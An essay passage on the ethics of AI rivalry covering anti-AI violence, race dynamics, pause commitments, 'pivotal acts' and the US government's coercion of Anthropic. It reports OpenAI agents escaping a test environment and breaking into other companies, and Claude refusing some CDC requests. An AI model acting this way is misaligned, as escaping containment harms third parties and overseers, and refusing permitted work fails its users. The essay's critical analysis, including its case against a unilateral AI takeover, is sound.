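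She should also keep open an offer to remove the chain, on terms that Ames knows and can meet without grovelling. Kant warned that blame must never turn into the belief that a person could not improve. The sentencing research suggests that it easily does, since people who dehumanised offenders more also thought them less suitable for rehabilitation. If Berg decides that Ames is a poisoner by nature, she can never say what would satisfy her, so her temporary measure becomes permanent.

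Third, she should spare people who are not responsible. This follows from what liability means, but contempt for one person tends to spread to everyone near him. If she thinks of her opponent as "the tannery", she includes Ames's apprentice, who may have been complaining about the vats for years.

Finally, she should avoid acts that would make later trust impossible. Kant made this the sixth preliminary article of *Perpetual Peace*, which bars states at war from using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, or inciting treason in the enemy state. He argued that without some trust in the enemy's way of thinking, nobody could make peace and the war would become one of extermination. It is one of three articles he said states must obey at once, whatever the circumstances.

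Kant's list forbids methods that exploit the enemy's ordinary reliance on others, because once they are used nobody can safely receive an envoy or lay down his arms. The test is not how much harm an act does, so assassination is forbidden even when killing one tyrant might save the thousands who would die in a battle, which the list allows. Britain's foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, acted in this spirit in February 1806, when a visitor offered to murder Napoleon. Fox had the man detained and wrote to warn the French foreign minister, Talleyrand. Their correspondence led to peace talks. The talks failed, but it is hard to imagine them starting if Fox had accepted the man's offer.

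Cole's false ten o'clock report comes uncomfortably close to what Kant forbids. It works because the other side relies on a routine channel, and they may never believe her reports again. Her best defence is that they had already ruined that channel themselves, and that the tamper-proof gauges she will propose require much less trust.

### Talking about a rival nation

Language about rivals in AI, chiefly the United States and China, seldom compares people to lice or worms. More often it turns a complaint about a government's conduct into a claim about the nature of its people. In April 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, described the contest with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". She added that China would be the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", although Japan had been one earlier. This is not dehumanisation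 in Haslam's sense, but it makes the dispute harder to settle because a government can change its conduct but not its people's ancestry.

Suppose an American official says that China will break any limit on training large AI models, or a Chinese official says the same of the United States. The claim may be true. One can ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind, such as a year of clean inspections. If none would, he is no longer assessing a threat. "Their laboratory hid two training runs from inspectors" is harsher than "they only understand force", but the other side can answer it, and it doesn't implicate a whole country.

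### Violence against AI company staff

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*, drawing on police and company statements, reports that the device set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. About an hour later, police detained a 20-year-old man near OpenAI's headquarters after a caller reported someone threatening to burn the building down. The year before, the company had locked down its San Francisco office over a threat from someone previously linked to an anti-AI activist group.

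The charges include attempted murder and arson, according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026). Prosecutors say the suspect feared that AI could cause human extinction. Investigators reportedly found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other leading figures in AI, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car fired a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people, but nobody has confirmed a connection. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had telephoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's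 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet tested the allegations, and the case provides little evidence about whether anyone's rhetoric led to the attack.

The reasoning that prosecutors describe deserves an answer, because other people may find it tempting. Suppose someone sincerely believes that an AI company's work will probably kill everyone. If he is right, the harm he wants to avert is vast, so killing one executive may look proportionate. It still fails nearly every other test:

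- It would not work. The company would appoint another chief executive and go on training models, as would its competitors.
- Milder courses remain open. Legislatures, courts, newspapers and protests are slow and often disappointing, but they have not been shut.
- A fire at four in the morning endangers whoever is in the house. A fire at the office endangers cleaners, and researchers who may have joined the company to make AI safer.
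- Thousands of people share the fear and any of them could act on it alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

Assassination is also first on Kant's list of wartime acts that destroy the trust needed for a later peace. Any agreement to slow down or inspect AI development needs similar trust, because company staff must speak candidly to critics and let outsiders in. People who fear for their families are more likely to hide where they work and to treat every critic as a possible attacker.

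Critics of AI companies therefore have reason to watch their language, perhaps most when they assign blame. Someone who attacks an executive to save humanity, as prosecutors allege happened here, would believe his violence was righteous, and blame encourages such violence more than contempt does. Executives are easy to portray as soulless machines, and in a 2005 experiment that Haslam describes, people linked businesspeople with automata more than with animals. But "He is murdering your children" may be more dangerous than "robot", even though it fully acknowledges the executive's humanity. A critic can still say that a named company is taking a risk it has no right to take, give the evidence, and say what the company should do instead. The companies owe their critics the same care, and should not hold a whole movement responsible for one man's alleged attack with a bottle of petrol.

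Altman responded within hours by publishing a photograph of his family, which he hoped would discourage further attacks. IBTimes UK also quotes him as writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". The photograph appeals to what Kelman called community, since it shows Altman among people who care about him. If Rai and his colleagues are right, it would do little to stop someone who thinks Altman deserves to die, though it might do more to remind that person that other people are asleep in the house.

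## When AI developers act alone

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly act alone when they make decisions that affect people all over the world. In the United States, a company doesn't need any public body's approval to train a stronger model. A company that holds back can't stop its rivals from going ahead. In 2026, several leaders of these companies said the industry should slow down, but they kept building, partly because they expected their rivals to do the same.

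### Has cooperation failed?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. This may be too pessimistic. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If each values racing alone at 4, both will race regardless, and only a penalty could stop them. But the value of racing alone may be only 2, because a company that wins a careless race may lose control of what it has built. Each company will then slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A company that says it would slow down if the others did is claiming that it values racing alone at 2 rather than 4, but its rivals cannot tell from the statement whether this is true.

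*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that help AI companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. The shared losses became easier to imagine on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

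A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included senior executives and wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. They were not yet asking for a slowdown. OpenAI took much the same position in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

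In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was time to slow down. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei warned that some agreements between rivals would need government support, since competition law generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting output.

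Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins".

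On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

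None of this limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The companies that want such a limit disagree about what it should be. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called hours later for limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people instead.

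So by December 2026 cooperation was badly incomplete, but it had not failed. The signatories resemble households that have set up a river board and agreed to test the water, but have not yet discussed how much waste anyone may discharge. A company can truthfully say that nobody has set a limit on speed, but that does not excuse it from the inspections it has promised, and it has a strong reason to help set the limit.

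### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

The people who founded these companies often feared the technology they were about to build. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, which he also presented as a route to safer AI. Amodei now gives a mild version of the argument, writing that not building would deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The full argument goes like this:

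1. If we do not build advanced AI, someone else will.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. So the world will be safer if we build it.
4. Nothing else we could do would make the world as much safer.
5. A company may build something dangerous if this makes the world safer than any alternative open to it.
6. So we may build it.

The claim that someone else will build powerful AI anyway is probably true, at least in the long run, because several companies could carry on if any one of them closed. But they might take longer. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, so a company that speeds up its arrival by a few months does some harm even if others would have built it later. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling. If four companies each build only because the other three will, each is right about its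 rivals, yet all four could stop together. The claim is therefore a better argument for an agreement to stop than for building.

Companies that each claim to be more careful than their rivals can't all be right. Amodei admits that Anthropic has also had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe ones. Outside evaluators could supply better evidence if they worked at several companies and published comparisons. Until they do, a company's opinion of its own care deserves about as much trust as Locke gave to people who judge their own cause. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is different, because it concerns governments as well as companies. Even if he is right, that is a reason to keep American companies ahead as a group, which they could do without racing one another.

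The inference to a safer world would be easy if a careful company took a careless one's place. Suppose the careless company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the careful one has a 4% chance. A straight swap cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. But a new company usually joins its rivals without replacing them. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (0.96 × 0.80) = 23.2%.

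The newcomer has made the world more dangerous unless its presence also makes the careless company safer. That company's risk would have to fall from 20% to about 16.7% to offset the risk the newcomer adds.

Anthropic claims that when it shows responsible practices are possible, its competitors copy them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. The best public example is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. However, he also concedes that a company influences others most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence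 as well as towards better practices, and considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect, and most of the evidence that competitors copy good practices comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the argument.

The claim that nothing else would help as much looks even weaker. The same people could test other companies' models, do safety research on existing systems, or campaign for a law. They could also run a company that stays a little behind the leaders. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, when the company is behind. His argument therefore supports having a careful AI company more than it supports having one that leads.

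The moral premise has an older counterpart in a case the philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, hears of a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to another man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams objected to any theory that makes it obvious that George should accept, because such a theory ignores people's special responsibility for their own actions. One can reply that George's integrity matters little to the people the weapons might kill. That reply has some force, but it works only if George would slow the research down, which a company at the front of its field can seldom claim to do.

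### People who never agreed to the risk

Even if all the factual premises are true and a company lowers the total risk by building, it still exposes people to a danger it creates, and nearly all of them have had no say. The company can reply that anyone sensible would accept a smaller risk in place of a larger one, much as a surgeon assumes that an unconscious patient would want an operation. But the public, unlike the patient, can answer, and some of its representatives have already objected. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They may be in the minority, but a company still cannot assume that people consent when it could ask their legislature.

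Building without permission, like Berg's treatment of the river at midnight, makes a decision for everyone. It is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic of several companies decides when a dangerous kind of system first exists. A company's financial interests make this bias toward optimism worse. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and its investors presumably did not expect the company to conclude that it should stop building.

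The accord gives each company auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's own board. Legal liability is a stronger form of accountability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed every AI regulation. That would help the victims of a break-in, but it would do nothing after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or killed the people who might have sued. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but it is hard to hold him to this promise unless he names a finding that would convince him.

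### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training stronger models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment. Under the new version, it would delay development in the face of a serious danger only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The company explained that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone.

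Kaplan used the "someone less careful" argument to justify carrying on, so the same doubts apply. Critics also complained that the company had dropped the promise just when keeping it might have begun to require sacrifices. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw merit in the new policy's emphasis on publishing risks, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would raise an alarm.

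Anthropic had a fair point about unconditional promises, since a pause that merely changes which company leads may achieve little. But it could have promised to stop at a stated level of danger if certain named competitors promised the same. If they refused, it would have lost nothing, and everyone would have learned something about who wants to slow down. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a scheme of this kind. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and the others would pause related work. They would resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. Antitrust law could be an obstacle, which is a good reason to ask a government to run the scheme.

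A promise that applies only when a company is well ahead will rarely apply when the leading companies are close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports his view that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

### What restraint has cost so far

Nine months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic nevertheless postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial that bars any model that advances the frontier from helping to improve the next generation for 14 days after that model's training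 ends.

He called the six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one rival was not waiting. Anthropic did continue smaller experiments during the delay, though, which UA.News says will make up some of the lost time. The waiting periods may be a better guide to the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic imposed 14 days on itself but wants the law to impose 60 to 90 on everyone. It may have chosen the shorter period partly to try the idea out cautiously, but the gap also suggests how much longer the company thinks it could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

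OpenAI paused training in response to a failure of its own. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, Axios reported in July. According to Free Press Journal, the company now also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before frontier runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman accepts that such checks and monitoring slow progress, but says the slowdown is well worth it.

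OpenAI seems to have remained a leading AI company despite pausing after the breach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, written after Amodei's September essay, Alberto still named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that dominate the frontier. A leading company can evidently interrupt its training for a time and keep its position, though this does not show that it could stop for six months. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since another escape would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought lawsuits. Its conduct therefore gives little evidence about what a company would do if restraint were expensive and the danger fell mainly on other people.

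Pausing alone is much easier to justify than building alone. It coerces nobody, and customers and shareholders have no right to a stronger model by a certain date. A company that pauses by mistake can start again, although patients may wait longer for treatments that AI would have helped to find. Amodei feels strongly about such delays because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The objection that a pause helps careless developers matters only if the company's presence was making them more careful. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to pause, but outsiders should be able to verify that it has. It can announce a halt to one kind of training and continue similar work under another name, which on-site evaluators could notice.

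### Pivotal acts

A few people have considered a far more drastic way out of the race. In a "pivotal act", one group would build a very powerful AI before anyone else and use it to stop every other project from building a dangerous one. The term is due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and made the best-known case for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His reasoning, in outline, is as follows:

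1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to.
2. A careful group that refuses to build it does not stop the rest.
3. So humanity survives only if something prevents all of them.
4. Governments are unlikely to agree on how to do this in time.
5. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to do it.
6. So somebody needs a powerful AI that is safe enough to carry out this one task.

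Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make such an AI safe, so he did not recommend that any existing company try. He later argued for an international treaty to halt development. But someone who accepted his reasoning and expected no treaty might want one responsible group to build such an AI first and then stop others from building one.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions that a group does harm by planning such an act, long before anyone attempts it. Other developers and governments that learn of the plan have reason to see the group as a threat, so they will hurry, hide their work or try to stop the group first. People inside the group also have reason to worry, because colleagues prepared to overpower the rest of the world might overpower them too. Critch also argued that even if the world needs some decisive change to make AI safe,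 one group need not bring it about alone. A developer could show governments what its AI can do, help them detect dangerous projects, and leave enforcement to public institutions.

Yudkowsky could answer that institutions have had years to act and have done very little. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the accord came only after AI agents had broken into other companies, and it still contains no limit on speed. But they also support Critch, because demonstrated danger got rival companies and a reluctant government to do more in a few months than years of warnings had, though nobody knows whether they will do enough.

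The group would also have to be right that a catastrophe was near, that no agreement could prevent it, that its own AI would do only what it intended, and that the world afterwards would be better. If it had an 80% chance of being right about each, and the four judgements were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of being right about all of them. The assumption about its own AI looks especially doubtful given that OpenAI could not keep its agents from attacking companies they had no instructions to attack. Any well-meaning group able to act could make the same mistake, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too, and nobody could undo the result.

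The act also would not be a last resort while companies are still hiring auditors and Congress has bills to consider. The case for it would be stronger if those efforts collapsed and a catastrophe really was imminent, and the objection that the survivors had never consented would then be unconvincing on its own. But the group would probably have to keep its plan secret, so nobody else could check whether the emergency was real. It would also use force against developers who were nowhere near building anything dangerous and had done nothing to make themselves liable to it.

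Kant held that people without a common judge may force one another to accept one. A group that relied on this argument would have to hand its power to a public authority and let that authority judge its actions. But once the group was strong enough to stop every other AI project in the world, nobody could force it to do either.

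## When governments coerce AI developers

A government can deal with an AI developer as a customer, and like any other buyer it may negotiate, reject the terms or buy elsewhere. It can also act as a lawmaker, with the power to forbid conduct, impose fines and requisition property, and with the public authority that Kant thought private enforcers lack. When officials fail to get what they want as customers and turn to their powers as lawmakers, they are judging a dispute in which they are a party, which was Locke's complaint about absolute monarchs.

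Officials who coerce an AI developer should meet at least five conditions. They should warn the company and hear its answer, give reasons that the evidence supports, and impose no more harm than the danger warrants. Someone independent should be able to overrule them. Their aim should be to avert a danger, not to retaliate against the company for something it was entitled to do, such as criticising them. In 2026 the US government twice used its powers against Anthropic in ways that tested these conditions.

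### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what went wrong, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch Claude off.

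In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That Korean War law lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

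At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the handover. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He called the decision final, although the department would keep using Claude for up to six months.

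In early March Hegseth issued formal designations against Anthropic under two laws. The older one, a defence procurement statute, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

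### The government's argument

The best argument for the government is that elected officials should control the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not a company's board. If Congress has allowed some use of force, a supplier that forbids it by contract is making military policy without being answerable to voters.

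Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, put it more bluntly in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He also says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on making such a call while under attack.

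Anthropic also builds limits into the model by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign that the company intended harm. But nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse to do, so the department could not rule out a refusal at a more critical moment.

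All this is a strong reason for the government to buy from another supplier, but not a reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have done. According to Mondaq, the government later conceded that he had no authority to impose that ban.

### The district court: "illegal and baseless"

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the defence statute, along with Hegseth's wider ban. She called the measures "illegal and baseless". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation or hide backdoors in it. But Anthropic had no access to the model once the department was running it, and the government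 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The government's remaining rationale was distrust of Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no plausible ground for thinking that the company would sabotage its own product. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "we are very close here".

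Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a government might first try to secure the supply and then look for a replacement. The threat and the designation conflict only if officials believed that Anthropic might poison its software, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply more of it. The memorandum made that claim, so Lin's objection holds against the memorandum but not against the argument about control.

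### The appeals court: two judges to one

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude was a security risk. The judges relied on restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute about whether the contract covered an operation abroad.

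The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic's motives do not matter, because a company that trains its product to refuse orders controls how the product operates, however good its reasons. Nobody has to believe that Anthropic is a saboteur, which is the weakest part of the government's case.

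Katsas and Rao also had a reason to defer. Soldiers may die if judges wrongly force an unreliable system on an army at war, while a company that officials wrongly exclude mostly loses money. The same court had compared these risks in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

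Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said she could not find "any evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. The law's wording strongly supports her view. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and lawyers usually read a general term at the end of such a list as covering only similar acts. If the phrase covers every form of control, a truck maker that fits a speed limiter is manipulating the truck, and the Secretary could blacklist the company for refusing to remove the limiter. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling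 gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

The majority could answer that the Secretary must still show a danger to national security, which a speed limiter rarely creates. But if judges also defer to him about what is dangerous, that requirement will protect few companies. Henderson's side seems to have the better argument about what Congress meant in 2018. The majority has still identified a real problem, which Congress could address with a law on products that refuse lawful orders.

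The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes and partly different risks. Claude remains barred from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

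### Was it retaliation?

The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Katsas and Rao found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Both motives were probably present, since Michael's memorandum mentions the contract terms first and the press later.

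One way to distinguish retaliation from the stated purpose is to ask what the department would have done to a company that refused the same term politely and in private. It would probably still have stopped buying from that company. It is harder to believe that Hegseth would have told every defence contractor to stop trading with it, because a narrower order would have kept Claude out of weapons systems just as well. When a measure goes far beyond its stated purpose and the person imposing it complains about the target's arrogance, retaliation is the most likely explanation for the excess.

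Hegseth's ban would also fail the test for countermeasures between states, which must end once the other side complies. He called the decision final, so Anthropic could not have ended the ban by complying, though Michael kept negotiating as if it could.

Retaliation also makes AI more dangerous. Anthropic had told its most powerful customer that the product was not reliable enough for a particular use. Governments need companies to admit such limits, but companies that see a competitor lose contracts after doing so may keep quiet about their own products' faults.

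### Was Anthropic coercing the government?

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Refusing to deal is coercive only if the person refusing owes what he withholds, and it is hard to see what Anthropic owed. The department had been using Claude under terms that included both limits, and it wanted to change them. If Anthropic refused, the department could continue under the existing terms or leave with Anthropic's help. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

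The accusation would be fairer if Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael says an Anthropic executive did question Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the department before the February announcements that the company did not object to that use. The accusation would also be stronger if every leading developer had refused together, because a handful of companies could then deny an elected government something it could not get elsewhere. Even then, Congress should decide what companies owe the armed forces, after hearing from both sides.

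A formal order under the Defense Production Act might have been better than the blacklist in one respect. The department would have used it to get what it said it needed, and Anthropic could have complied, been paid and challenged the order in court. But the order would have made people help with something they thought unsafe and wrong, and it is unsettled whether the act can force a company to rewrite its terms in this way.

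### The June export-control order

In June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models, on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes a "wave of criticism" within about a day.

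Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, and American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check each user's nationality may be able to comply only by cutting off everyone. Even if Anthropic had other reasons for disabling the models completely, the order burdened many customers whom nobody suspected of anything.

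The order differs from the blacklist because the danger may come from what the models can do, regardless of who sells them. Michael had said in May that an earlier Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and patching weaknesses in software. A model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, so some restriction could be justified even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong.

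Officials who cite national security to justify coercing an AI developer should be able to say specifically what the models can do, who might misuse them, and why existing safeguards would not prevent that misuse. If publishing the details would help attackers, officials can show them to the company and a judge in private.

The length of such an order and the reason it ends also matter. A week's suspension while engineers fix a known fault resembles the temporary measure that a river board's slowness would justify, while an order with no end date is much closer to a ban. If officials lift the order once the company has fixed the fault, that is some evidence that the fault was their real concern. If they lifted it because Anthropic agreed to drop a lawsuit or change its terms for military use, the order would look more like a bargaining tool than a safety measure. Anthropic was already in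 court against the same government, which is a reason to check for retaliation but does not prove it.

The headline facts are therefore not enough to judge the June order, but they do show what it would need in order to pass.

| | Measures of February and March | What the June order needed in order to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Poor: three days to accept new terms, and no hearing on the alleged risk before the ban | A warning and a hearing, or a danger too urgent for either |
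| Reasons | Weak on sabotage, much stronger on refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude | A named capability, with evidence that safeguards were inadequate |
| Proportionality | Hegseth's ban on all trade fails; keeping Claude out of defence work is defensible | No narrower remedy, such as blocking certain users or functions |
| Review | Good: two courts examined the measures, and one stopped some of them within weeks | A quick appeal to someone outside the agency that issued it |
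| No retaliation | Judges disagree; Hegseth's ban very probably fails | The same treatment for rivals' models with the same abilities |

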